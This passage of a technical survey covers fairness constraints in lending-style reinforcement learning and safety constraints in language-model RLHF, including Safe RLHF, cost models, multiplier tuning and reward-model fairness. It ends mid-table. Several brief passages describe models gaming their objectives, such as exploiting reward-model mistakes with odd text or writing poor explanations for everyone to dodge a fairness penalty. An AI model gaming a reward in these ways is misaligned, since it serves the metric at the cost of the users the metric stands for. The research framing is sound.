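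The multi-task method builds a cautious set of policies that meet the limit on every task, and it has the same kind of zero-violation theorem. The starting policy must be fair on all the tasks, which is harder to arrange. When the margin between the limit and the starting policy's known unfairness is below 1, halving it quadruples the part of the regret bound that covers the early, cautious period.

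These proofs do not apply to deep networks because they rely on counting how often the program has seen each state and action. A network that handles millions of different applicants may never see the same state twice. Satija and colleagues therefore built two deep versions on PPO. One uses approximate bounds similar to those of constrained policy optimisation. The other uses an adjustable multiplier, and they know of no bound on its worst violation.

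In a simulated running task with a moderately strict limit, both deep versions stayed within the limit throughout training, while plain PPO exceeded it. In a maze, small agents could take a shortcut that was too narrow for large ones. Small agents happened to find the goal sooner even under the random starting policy, so every method began with a large gap between the groups, and the two fair versions brought it within the limit only later.

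### From the training data to new applicants

A policy can also meet its constraints on the training data but violate them on new people, because training may fit chance patterns in the sample. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, proved that if a class of models can learn reliably from enough examples without constraints, it can also do so with them, apart from a small error in both performance and meeting the constraints.

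For a large network, "enough examples" may be more than a bank has. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter et al., 2019) splits the data to reduce this problem. One part trains the model and the other adjusts the multipliers, so the model cannot meet the limit by memorising the examples used to check it. Both results concern one-off predictions, where a decision does not change later applicants.

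Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), go further and let the program decline to produce a model at all. The user defines a measure *g* that is positive when the result is unacceptable, such as the approval gap minus 10 points. The designer then has to build a training algorithm *a* that satisfies

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

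where *D* is the training data and δ is a small number such as 0.05. The probability refers to the luck of the sample. If many banks drew their own samples and ran the same algorithm, at most 5% of them would end up with an unacceptable policy.

The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses the first part to choose one candidate and the second to test whether that candidate meets the limit with enough confidence. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

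Suppose the bank wants group B's approval rate to be no more than 10 points below group A's, with δ = 0.05. The candidate approves 60% of group A and 56% of group B in the test data, a gap of 4 points. With *n* people from each group, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray by chance, adds a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

For *n* = 400, the margin is 8.7 points. The true gap could be as large as 12.7 points, so the algorithm returns no solution. For *n* = 1,000, the margin is 5.5 points and the upper bound is 9.5, so the candidate passes. It needs at least 833 people per group to pass.

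Student's *t*-test gives a smaller margin, 5.7 points for *n* = 400, and the same candidate would pass with the smaller sample. But this test assumes that the averages roughly follow a bell curve, so its guarantee is only approximate. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such assumptions *quasi-Seldonian*. (A *Seldonian* algorithm, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, has the full guarantee.)

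Equal opportunity takes more data, because only applicants who would repay count toward it. If 40% of group B would repay, the bank needs about 2,080 applicants from that group to find 833 who would, and it has to know which applicants those are.

The guarantee depends on separate test data, which the algorithm uses to test only one candidate policy. If a bank tested 20 unfair policies, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the probability that at least one passed would be about 64%. A bank therefore loses the guarantee if it keeps submitting new candidates to the same test data until one passes.

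Thomas and colleagues used records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict whether a student's grades would be above a threshold. They tested five definitions of fairness, and only their algorithms reliably met the limit under all five. Two existing fairness methods each failed under at least one definition.

This is the only guarantee here that applies fully to deep networks. The test uses only the decisions of a finished policy, so it doesn't matter whether a table or a network with billions of parameters produced them. Training can use any of the methods in the earlier sections, as long as it doesn't use the test data.

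### Testing a policy that makes a series of decisions

Thomas and colleagues test a new policy's long-run effects on records from the old policy by using *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to histories that the new policy would have made more likely. The weights multiply with each decision, so if the new policy is 1.2 times as likely to make each of 20 recorded decisions, that history gets a weight of about 38. A few histories can then dominate the estimate, so long sequences need a lot of data.

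They tested this in a simulation of insulin doses for a person with type 1 diabetes, where each history covered one day. An ordinary algorithm with a penalty for low blood sugar in its reward often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The version with a safety test never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the original policy with one to five months of data.

The constraint in this experiment required the new policy to be no worse than the old one. When the algorithm finds no solution, the old policy stays in place, which is reasonable if that policy is acceptable. But if a bank's existing policy already discriminates, the discrimination continues.

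### When the applicants change

The safety test assumes that future applicants resemble those in the data. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) relaxes this assumption by letting the shares of different kinds of people change, as long as each kind stays the same. Suppose the bank approves 60% of group A everywhere, and 60% of group B in cities but only 40% in the countryside. If half of group B lives in cities, the gap is 10 points. If that share falls to 30%, the gap grows to 14 points even though the policy is the same. A bank that expects the share to be anywhere between 30% and 70% therefore needs a policy that passes the test at 30%.

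*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) applies the test to the later effects of a decision, such as a borrower's financial position some time after a loan. The bank needs records of those effects from loans made under an earlier policy.

Neither extension covers every way applicants can change. Loans and rejections alter people's scores, so the people within each group may change too. The bank can retrain every month and test a new candidate policy on fresh applicants, but each test gives an unfair policy another chance to pass by luck. If the bank tests an unfair policy each month at δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one passes within a year is 46%. To keep the risk for the whole year below 5%, it could divide δ by 12. With a measured gap of 4 points, each monthly test would then need 1,523 people per group instead of 833.

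## What does a fairness constraint cost, and who bears it?

Even if we prove that a policy meets its fairness limit, we still don't know how much profit the bank gives up or who else loses. The loss of profit can be small, and a fairer policy may even earn more over time. But a bank can also meet a limit by turning away good applicants or by lending to people who can't repay.

### The price of fairness

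The *price of fairness* is the share of the best attainable profit that the bank loses by meeting the limit:

$$1 - \frac{\text{best profit within the limit}}{\text{best profit without the limit}}$$

In the example of 40 applicants, cutting the approval gap from 45 points to 30 lowered profit from 0.8 to 0.4, so the price of fairness was 50% of profit. In simulations, researchers can only estimate this price, because they rarely know the best policies. For example, SELLF, the method for hidden repayment outcomes, made 61% less profit than plain PPO in the lending simulation, but the price was 61% only if both methods found the best policies available to them.

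Jabbari and Wang ask how high the price can get in the worst case. Their model resembles the earlier lending simulation. A person with score $x$ repays with probability $p(x)$, and the score changes by $C^+$ after a repayment and by a negative amount $C^-$ after a default. If $D_g(x)$ is the share of group $g$ with score $x$ and $\pi_g(x)$ is the probability of approval, the group's average score after one round is

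$$\mu_g' = \mu_g + \sum_x \pi_g(x)\,D_g(x)\,\big[p(x)\,C^+ + (1-p(x))\,C^-\big]$$

The fairness limit applies to these averages, not to approval rates. It requires $|\mu_A' - \mu_B'| \le \alpha$.

In a single round, the share of profit the bank loses can approach 100% as the limit on the score gap between groups tightens. For example, say everyone in group A has a score of 61 and always repays, while everyone in group B has a score of 60 and repays half the time. Repayment adds 10 points and default subtracts 10. The bank gains one unit on a repaid loan and loses one on a default. Loans to group B therefore change neither the bank's expected profit nor the group's average score. Loans to group A are profitable, but approving a share *s* of the group widens the gap from 1 to 1 + 10*s*.

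| Largest gap allowed (points) | Share of group A approved | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 100% | 0% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

At a limit of 2 points, the bank rejects 90% of a group that always repays, and group B gains nothing. The example is extreme because the repayment rate doubles over one point of score, but it is possible under the model.

Jabbari and Wang prove that the price can be just as high when the two groups are almost identical. For example, 2% of each group could be in the position above, while the other 98% of both groups have the same low score and no chance of repaying. The groups then differ in only 2% of their members. However, lending to every reliable applicant in group A then produces a gap of only 0.22 points, so the price is zero with a limit of 2 points and reaches 90% only if the limit is 0.04 points. The result also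 covers only policies that never make loans expected both to lose money and to lower the borrower's score.

These are worst cases, and the loss can be small in practice. *Mind the Gap* (Zhou, 2023) analysed data on defendants released before trial under electronic monitoring and found that small changes to a simple scorecard could more than halve the disparities in supervision with comparatively little loss of value.

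### Spreading the cost over many rounds

A bank that lends for many rounds can invest in weaker applicants early and profit from them later. Suppose a fair policy earns 15 units a round instead of 20 for the first 10 rounds, and 20 after that. Fairness then reduces total profit by 25% over 10 rounds, 2.5% over 100 and 0.25% over 1,000. This calculation, like Jabbari and Wang's, does not discount future profit. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first 10 rounds carry 65% of the total weight, so the reduction never falls below about 16%.

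Jabbari and Wang's theorem concerns a simple investment policy. Call a person *eligible* if a loan would not lower their score on average. In both groups, the bank keeps lending to every eligible person who has repaid all their earlier loans. Let $p_{\text{fail}}$ be the highest default probability of any eligible person and $x_{\max}$ the highest possible score. The theorem assumes that

- no policy lends to ineligible people;
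- eligible people contribute more to group A's average score than to group B's, by more than β points;
- $p_{\text{fail}}$ is at most $\beta/(N x_{\max})$, where *N* is a large constant;
- each repayment cuts a person's default probability to a third or less, and people with the highest score always repay.

Then, with probability at least 99%, the gap in average scores after enough rounds is smaller than the initial gap by more than β/2. The price of fairness in the long run is at most proportional to $p_{\text{fail}}$, provided that

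$$\alpha \ge \beta + \max(\Gamma_A, \Gamma_B)$$

where $\Gamma_g$ is the amount that ineligible people contribute to group *g*'s average score. The gap shrinks because scores have a maximum. Once eligible borrowers in both groups have reached it, the remaining difference comes mostly from people who never get loans.

The assumptions exclude most of the borrowers who need investment. On a 100-point scale with β = 5, eligible people must default no more than 5% of the time, even before dividing by *N*. The "investment candidates" of the first section default 20–50% of the time. A borrower who repays 95% of the time is unprofitable only if a default costs the bank more than 19 times what a repayment earns. The limit α must also be fairly loose. If a fifth of each group is ineligible, with an average score of 30, those people contribute 6 points and α must be at least 11.

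A second theorem drops the cap on defaults and reduces the long-run loss from the fairness constraint to zero. It requires the bank to lend to each person many times before updating their score by the average result. If repayment adds 2 points and default subtracts 1, a bank planning for 100 rounds would have to make about 70 loans to each person per update.

Jabbari and Wang tested the one-round price on FICO credit scores of white and Black Americans and on synthetic scores. The price reached zero at a looser limit with the FICO scores than with the synthetic ones. The FICO scores were real, but the experiment assumed that the repayment probability rises linearly with the score from 0 to 1.

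The multi-round test used only synthetic data, with a million people and 100 rounds. The investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more in total than a policy that maximised immediate profit and two policies that limited the gap in every round. However, the published settings violate the model's assumption that any loan profitable for the bank also raises the borrower's score on average. With a gain of 2 points for repayment and a loss of 14 for default, a borrower who repays 60% of the time loses 4.4 points on average, while the bank makes a profit. The 14 may be a misprint, since the paper describes a different setting with a loss of 10 as harsher.

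### Loans that lower a group's scores

A bank can meet a fairness limit and still harm the people the limit is meant to protect. Liu and colleagues show that equal approval rates lower a disadvantaged group's average score when two conditions hold. First, the group's average would fall if the bank approved its members at the rate that is most profitable for the better-off group. Second, the disadvantaged group is a small enough share of the applicants.

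The simulation adds 75 points to a borrower's score for a repayment and subtracts 150 for a default, so a loan raises the score on average if the probability of repayment is above two-thirds. In a disadvantaged group, for example, 20% of people might repay with probability 0.9, 30% with 0.7 and 50% with 0.4. The bank approves the most reliable people first.

| Approval rate | Change in the group's average score |
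|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 |
| 50% | +12.75 |
| 70% | +0.75 |
| 80% | −5.25 |

A bank that breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.8 would approve 20% of the disadvantaged group. In the other group, 80% of people repay with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.4, so the bank would approve 80%. If it must approve both groups at the same rate, the effect on the disadvantaged group depends on that group's share of applicants. Raising the shared rate from 50% to 80% earns 0.1 units on each extra loan to the better-off group and loses 0.4 on each one to the disadvantaged group, so it is profitable as long as the disadvantaged group makes up less than a fifth of applicants. The bank then approves 80% of both groups, and the disadvantaged group's average score falls by 5.25 points. If the group makes up between a fifth and a half of applicants, the bank stops at 50%, which is the best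 possible rate for the group's scores.

In a simulation using FICO scores, with Black people making up 18% of the population, requiring equal approval rates lowered Black borrowers' average score when a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned. It did not when a default cost ten times what a repayment earned, because the bank then lent less to everyone. Equal opportunity never lowered the average in the simulation, but Liu and colleagues prove that it can. It can also reduce lending to a disadvantaged group if the bank already approves a larger share of that group's repayers than of the other group's, which can happen when the disadvantaged group has a few very reliable borrowers and many unreliable ones.

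If the bank underestimates a group's scores, it lends the group too little, and a fairness rule is more likely to help. The model covers only one round and assumes that rejection does not affect anyone's score.

D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Is Not Static*, used simulations to study what such rules do over many rounds. In their task of dividing attention among sites, the fairest policy they tested sent each unit of attention to the site where an incident was most likely. Yu and colleagues reran this policy and found that incident rates swung up and down, because each site became more dangerous while the agent attended to the others. With ten sites instead of five, the average rate grew out of control.

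### Closing the gap from above

*Levelling down* means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off instead of helping the other. It can be the cheapest way to comply. In the example of 40 applicants, the bank can close its equal-opportunity gap either by making the three extra approvals in group B described earlier or by rejecting five people it had approved in group A, four of whom would repay.

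| | Original decisions | Three more approvals in group B | Five fewer approvals in group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved in group A | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Repayers approved in group B | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Profit | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Price of fairness | – | 50% | 0% |

The bank loses nothing by rejecting the five applicants. Four would have repaid, earning it 0.8 units in total, and one would have defaulted, costing it 0.8. The price of fairness is zero only because it doesn't count the loss to the four people who would have repaid but no longer get a loan.

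FICO data show the same pattern. Valdrighi and colleagues compared lending policies that equalise rejection rates between Black and white applicants with policies that reduce the rejection rate for the group rejected more often. Both lowered the score that Black applicants needed. But as the weight on fairness approached 0.4, the equalising policies also raised the score that white applicants needed from about 600 to 700, while the other policies left it almost unchanged.

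A program that writes text can level down too. In *COFFEE*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied programs that explain to users why a film might suit them. In Amazon reviews, men mentioned more features of a film than women did, and a program trained on the reviews gave men more detailed explanations. The researchers penalised any difference in expected quality between a user's explanation and the one the same user would get if their gender were different. They warned that the program could avoid the penalty by writing poor explanations for everyone.

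To prevent this, they split the fairness reward with a weight η. The program gets a reward proportional to η for raising quality on the worse side and one proportional to 1 − η for lowering it on the better side. At η = 0.5 the two incentives are equally strong, and at η = 0.9 the incentive to raise the worse side is nine times as strong as the incentive to lower the better side. The designer has to choose both η and the overall fairness weight. For a bank, a minimum approval rate among people in group B who would repay would be simpler. With a minimum of 75%, rejecting people in group A would not help the bank comply.

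### Policies that everyone would replace

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) make a more general objection in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. They prove that several fairness definitions almost always lead to *dominated* policies, meaning that every stakeholder in a large class would prefer the same alternative. In their main example, a college's stakeholders may disagree about how much graduation and diversity matter, but none of them objects to more of either.

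For example, suppose a college has 70 places. Among majority applicants, 50 would each graduate with probability 0.8 and 40 with probability 0.4. Among minority applicants, 20 would certainly graduate and the rest would not.

| | Most graduates | Equal admission rates among those who would graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Minority students admitted | 20 | 15 |
| Majority students admitted | 50 | 55 |
| Expected graduates | 60 | 57 |
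| Minority admission rate among those who would graduate | 100% | 75% |
| Majority admission rate among those who would graduate | 71% | 75% |

Equalising the rates reduces both graduation and diversity. With only 70 places, any policy that equalises them must reject some minority applicants who are certain to graduate. Admitting those applicants in place of majority students would improve both totals.

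Nilforoshan and colleagues' theorem covers definitions of fairness based on cause and effect. One requires equal admission rates across groups among people who would graduate if admitted, and also among people who would not. Another prominent definition would force the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies et al., 2023) extends the argument to other common definitions.

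The argument is strong against exact equality but weaker against a loose limit. In the college example, the policy with the most graduates has a gap of 29 points, so a limit of 30 would allow it. A limit that applied only when minority applicants had the lower rate would not affect it. The argument also depends on judging a policy only by its results. Someone who values equal treatment for its own sake could reasonably keep the "dominated" policy. The law may also forbid the preferred alternative. The US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, and Valdrighi and colleagues note that lenders may not be free to use different score thresholds for different groups.

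*Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) first discards dominated policies, meaning those that another policy beats for one group without hurting the other, and then picks the least unfair of the rest. If an approved repayer counts as a benefit, the first step would rule out the five rejections in the lending table, because the original decisions are better for group A and equal for group B. It would also rule out the original decisions, because the three extra approvals help group B and don't affect group A. The method accounts for the groups' welfare but not the bank's profit, so a bank would have to add its own budget.

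### Choosing a better target

To address delayed harm, Jabbari and Wang constrain people's later scores instead of the decisions. They argue that this makes the bank invest in the group with the lower average. That works only if levelling down is not cheaper for the bank, and in the one-round example above, the bank met the limit by refusing loans to group A. The safety test in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, described earlier, can also enforce limits on later effects. For example, requiring that the disadvantaged group's average score not fall would rule out the 80% approval rate in the earlier table but allow any rate up to about 71%.

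Protecting the worst-off group addresses levelling down more directly. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, when a policy minimises the higher of the two groups' losses, giving fairness more weight never lowers either group's approval rate. Giving fairness more weight can also leave the bank better off later. A loan to an applicant at the break-even point costs the bank nothing on average. If the applicant repays, the next loan to them is profitable, and if they default, the bank can reject them next time.

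In the FICO simulation, a default lowered an applicant's score by 150 points and a repayment raised it by 37.5, 75 or 150. Weights on fairness below about 0.09, 0.19 and 0.27 respectively were too low even for the bank, because a fairer policy was at least as good for both sides after one round of score changes, and better for at least one. At these three thresholds, the score Black applicants needed for a loan fell from about 655 to 620, 580 and 550, while the score white applicants needed did not change. When the policies equalised rejection rates instead, the bank did best with no weight on fairness, because it lost too much by rejecting white applicants.

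A bank's gain does not always help borrowers, however. Valdrighi and colleagues also tested an extreme case in which repayment added nothing to a borrower's score. When the bank measured its results by accuracy, lending more to Black applicants improved them, because borrowers defaulted, their scores fell, and rejecting them the next time was more often correct.

Liu and colleagues suggest optimising welfare directly, by raising the disadvantaged group's average score as far as possible while capping the bank's lost profit. In the earlier table, the best approval rate for the group's score is 50%, which costs the bank 3 units for every 100 people in the group. If the bank will give up only 1 unit, it should approve 30%. This approach depends on accurate predictions of how loans affect borrowers, and it ignores the other group. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) instead measures the interests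 of the decision-maker and the people affected separately, and maps the possible trade-offs before anyone chooses a policy. It finds that randomised decisions improve these trade-offs most when the aim is to equalise outcomes between groups.

All of these methods still depend on someone choosing the right quantity to constrain or maximise. Yu and colleagues warn that the optimal way to satisfy a constraint may not be the most socially acceptable one. If the bank with 40 applicants has to close its equal-opportunity gap using only the options in the lending table, its most profitable choice is to reject five more people in group A. This closes the gap at no cost to the bank, but group B gets no additional loans.

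## How are constraints built into language-model training?

Developers tune a language model on human preferences in two steps. People first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. If it gives two answers the scores *r* and *r′*, it predicts that people prefer the first with probability σ(*r* − *r′*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A difference of 1 therefore means 73%. An algorithm such as PPO then changes the language model to maximise

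$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The state is the prompt *x*, and the action is the complete answer *y*. The second term penalises the tuned model π for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, training could produce odd text that exploits mistakes in the reward model. The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

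### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

A single score for each answer hides the trade-off between helpfulness and safety. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a complete answer is more helpful in a narrow sense, but a refusal is safer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked crowdworkers to judge the two qualities separately. The workers marked an answer unsafe if it posed a risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

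The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harm data trained a *cost model*. The cost model also learned from the safe and unsafe labels, which set the zero point of its scores so that a positive score means harmful. If *c* is the cost, σ(*c*) is roughly the predicted probability that a worker would call the answer unsafe, so a cost of 2 means 88% and a cost of −2 means 12%.

Dai and colleagues first wrote down a limit of zero on the cost of every answer. They considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and limited the expected cost instead:

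$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[c(x,y)\right] + d \le 0$$

where a larger *d* makes the limit stricter. A Lagrange multiplier then moves during training, as it did for the bank. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that also take images, gives the update as

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C(\theta_k)$$

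where α is a step size and $J_C$ is the current excess over the limit, which the program estimates from a moving average of recent costs. Working with the logarithm keeps the multiplier positive, but it also makes a small multiplier slow to react. With α = 0.5 and an excess of 0.4, a multiplier of 1 grows by 22% in one update and a multiplier of 0.1 by only 2%.

*BeaverTails* (2023) had used an adjustable multiplier to train Alpaca-7B a few months earlier, and costs fell while rewards rose. Dai and colleagues trained the same model in three rounds, with researchers writing new attack prompts before the second and third. Human evaluators found the resulting model more helpful and less harmful. Alpaca-7B is a small model from 2023, so its scores are now of historical interest, but papers from 2025 and 2026 still use Safe RLHF as their baseline.

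### A search over one number

For a fixed multiplier, the constrained problem becomes ordinary RLHF with the *net reward* *r* − λ*c*, and its solution has a simple formula. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot help. The net reward minus β log(π/$\pi_{\text{ref}}$) must therefore be the same for every answer to a prompt, which gives

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big((r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

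where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is the starting model with each answer reweighted by the exponential of its net reward. The only unknown is λ.

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a dangerous question. It gives harmful instructions with probability 0.5 (reward 2, cost 2), gives a safe general answer with probability 0.3 (reward 1, cost −0.5), and refuses with probability 0.2 (reward −1, cost −1). The table shows the reweighted policy for β = 1, with rounded percentages.

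| Multiplier | Harmful | Safe answer | Refusal | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 18% | 2% | 1.51 | 1.77 |
| 0.75 | 38% | 55% | 7% | 0.42 | 1.24 |
| 1.05 | 22% | 68% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.02 |
| 1.5 | 8% | 77% | 15% | −0.37 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 71% | 29% | −0.64 | 0.43 |

The expected cost can only fall as the multiplier rises, because its slope is minus the variance of the cost divided by β. A program can therefore find the right multiplier by repeatedly halving the range it searches. Starting with the range from 0 to 3, it tries 1.5, which is stricter than necessary, then 0.75, which is too loose, and continues until it reaches 1.05.

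In the monitoring task, many policies tied for best at the right weights, and some of them broke the limits. The penalty for drifting also prevents such ties in language-model training. Each multiplier has exactly one best policy, so the right multiplier, once known, would work as a fixed weight.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining the language model. Its method, LARA, samples several answers to each of a small set of prompts, scores them, and finds the Lagrange multiplier at which the reweighted answers just meet the constraint's limit. When a user sends a prompt, the unchanged model writes *N* answers and the program returns the one with the highest net reward. If the limit changes, only the multiplier has to be recomputed.

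Chittepu and colleagues prove that the estimated multiplier approaches the correct one as the numbers of prompts and answers grow, but their bound is extremely loose. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, multipliers up to 2 and β = 1, getting one of its error terms below 0.1 requires more than 600 billion answers per prompt. Picking the best of *N* answers also differs from drawing one answer from the reweighted policy. In the example, at a multiplier of 1.05, the best of ten answers is the safe one 97% of the time, compared with 68% for a single draw from the reweighted policy, which is stricter than the limit requires.

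The calibrated multiplier still worked well in experiments. For Llama-3.2-3B it was 0.6. Smaller values broke the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. When separate models scored answers to 1,024 test prompts, LARA had the best balance among the methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF did better.

GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, gave similar ratings for multipliers of 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues argue that it merges helpfulness and harmlessness into one overall judgment, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That is plausible, but its ratings would also be similar if the multiplier mostly changed features that affect only the scoring models' ratings.

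### Multipliers or a fixed hinge penalty?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that the guarantees for moving multipliers cover only the average of all the policies in a training run. A developer releases one model, and averaging the parameters of large networks is not a realistic option. They replace the multiplier with a fixed hinge penalty on the expected cost, $J_c$:

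$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

where $J_r$ is the expected reward and *d* is now the limit itself. Their theorem assumes that rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ and that training finds the best policy for this objective. If λ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the policy then exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much as the best compliant policy.

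The proof also has an unstated assumption that the best compliant policy has a non-negative reward. Suppose that policy has a reward of −1, and another policy has a reward of +1 but exceeds the limit by 0.15. With $R_{\max}$ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the theorem allows a weight of 10. The second policy then scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is higher than the compliant policy's −1, even though its excess is larger than ε. Doubling the weight fixes the theorem. The assumption that training finds the best policy is harder to fix, because nobody can guarantee it for a neural network.

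Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model with one that learns only from safe and unsafe labels, not from rankings. To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained a model with each combination, and people judged the models' answers to prompts from the researchers' own test set.

| Cost model | Training method | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Moving multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
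| Safe RLHF | Hinge penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Moving multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Hinge penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The new cost model alone raised the share of safe answers by about 11 percentage points, and the hinge penalty alone raised it by about 6. Together they raised it by almost 30. In a comparison on 1,172 prompts, people preferred the full method to Safe RLHF 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting each tie as half a win.

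Pandit and colleagues still had to choose the hinge penalty's weight by trying several. In theory, any weight above the right multiplier gives the same policy, so weights of 2 and 30 would both produce the 1.05 row of the earlier table. In practice, a weight of 30 pushed every answer into the safe region but made the model much less helpful. Noisy cost estimates may be the reason, since a large weight magnifies their errors.

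Their explanation of what was wrong with the old cost model is doubtful. They argue that *K* answers produce *K*(*K* − 1)/2 comparisons but only *K* labels, so the rankings can raise a harmless answer's cost above zero. But the training formula that Dai and colleagues published includes both answers' labels in every comparison, so the number of label terms grows as fast as the number of comparisons. If a safe answer always ranks as more harmful than a safer one with a cost of −0.9, the formula gives the first answer a cost of −0.45, which still counts as safe.

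The measured errors are more serious. On 1,000 labelled examples, the old cost model marked 422 of the 466 safe answers as unsafe, while a new one trained on the same data marked only 22 of them as unsafe. However, Dai and colleagues had found that their model's scores separated safe and unsafe answers into two clusters. The old model also caught every unsafe answer, so a misplaced cut-off could explain much of the difference.

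Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, keep the multiplier and prove a result about the final policy. They replace the latest excess $g_t$ in the multiplier's update with

$$2g_t - g_{t-1}$$

If the excess falls from 0.10 to 0.06, the multiplier changes as if the excess were 0.02, which damps the oscillations. The sum of these steps equals the running sum of past excesses plus the latest one. This is the proportional-integral control described in the section on multipliers, applied to the multiplier's logarithm. The version in the proof also uses a similar prediction for the policy.

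The theorem assumes that some policy meets every limit with room to spare, that rewards are bounded, and that the starting model gives every possible answer at least some minimum probability. If each update is exact, the distance to the best policy and multiplier shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. For a neural network with bounded update errors and smoothly varying probabilities, the policy only gets within some distance of the best one, and that distance depends on the errors and the minimum probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so the minimum probability is tiny and the theorem does not show how close a real model would get.

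Li and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca-7B with the scoring models from Safe RLHF. Their method met the safety limit and achieved higher reward and safety scores than the ordinary multiplier. But they chose large step sizes to make the ordinary multiplier unstable, so the experiment shows that their method tolerates large steps, not that it beats a well-tuned multiplier. The experiment also used standard PPO for the policy, without the prediction that the proof relies on.

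Pandit and colleagues are right that a guarantee about averages does not suit a model that a company releases once. But the hinge penalty is not necessary, because the right multiplier also determines a single policy that meets the limit. In their experiment, replacing the cost model alone helped more than replacing the multiplier alone.

### A fairness limit on the reward model

A limit on harm does not compare groups. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add such a comparison at an earlier stage, when the reward model learns from human preferences. Each comparison in the data comes with a group *S*, which can describe the user or the people in the prompt. For group *i*, let

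$$q_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big) \mid S = i\right], \qquad |q_1 - q_i| \le \gamma_i$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that people preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. If $q_1$ is 80%, $q_2$ is 65% and the limit $\gamma_2$ is 5 points, the reward model violates the constraint by 10 points. Every group has to match only group 1, so nine groups need eight comparisons instead of 36. The price is that groups 2 and 3 may differ by 10 points if each is within 5 points of group 1.

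This constraint is closer to equal accuracy than to demographic parity, as Choi and colleagues call it, because $q_i$ measures how confidently the reward model predicts the choices people made. If people in every group prefer stereotyped answers, a reward model that predicts every group's choices equally well satisfies the constraint. A reward model could also satisfy it by predicting group 1's choices less well, which would be levelling down. Two other versions compare the groups separately within correctly and incorrectly ranked pairs, or within categories of a permitted attribute such as age.

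The algorithm, FARO, uses the Lagrangian method, but it trains a new reward model from a random start before each update of the multipliers. After *T* rounds it averages the parameters of all the reward models. According to the theorem, with probability 1 − δ, the result exceeds its limits by at most

$$\rho + \frac{a R}{\sqrt{T}} + b\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here ρ is the error from imperfect training in each round, *R* is the cap on the multipliers, *n* is the number of comparisons from the smallest group, and *a* and *b* are factors left unspecified in the theorem. Apart from *b*, the last term equals the margin in the earlier safety test, which is about 9 points for 400 comparisons at δ = 0.05.

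This bound does not cover neural networks because its proof assumes that the averaged model's gaps are no larger than the average of the individual models' gaps. That holds when the gaps are convex functions of the parameters, but not for networks in general. FARO therefore depends on the kind of averaging that Pandit and colleagues consider impossible for large models.

According to a second theorem, a language model tuned with the fair reward is at least as fair as one tuned with an ordinary reward, apart from the error above. The proof uses the reweighting formula and relies on the claim that a smaller gap in the reward model always leads to a smaller gap in the policy. That claim is false in some simple cases. Suppose the starting model gives the preferred answer 50% of the time for group A and 20% of the time for group B, and β = 1.

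| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
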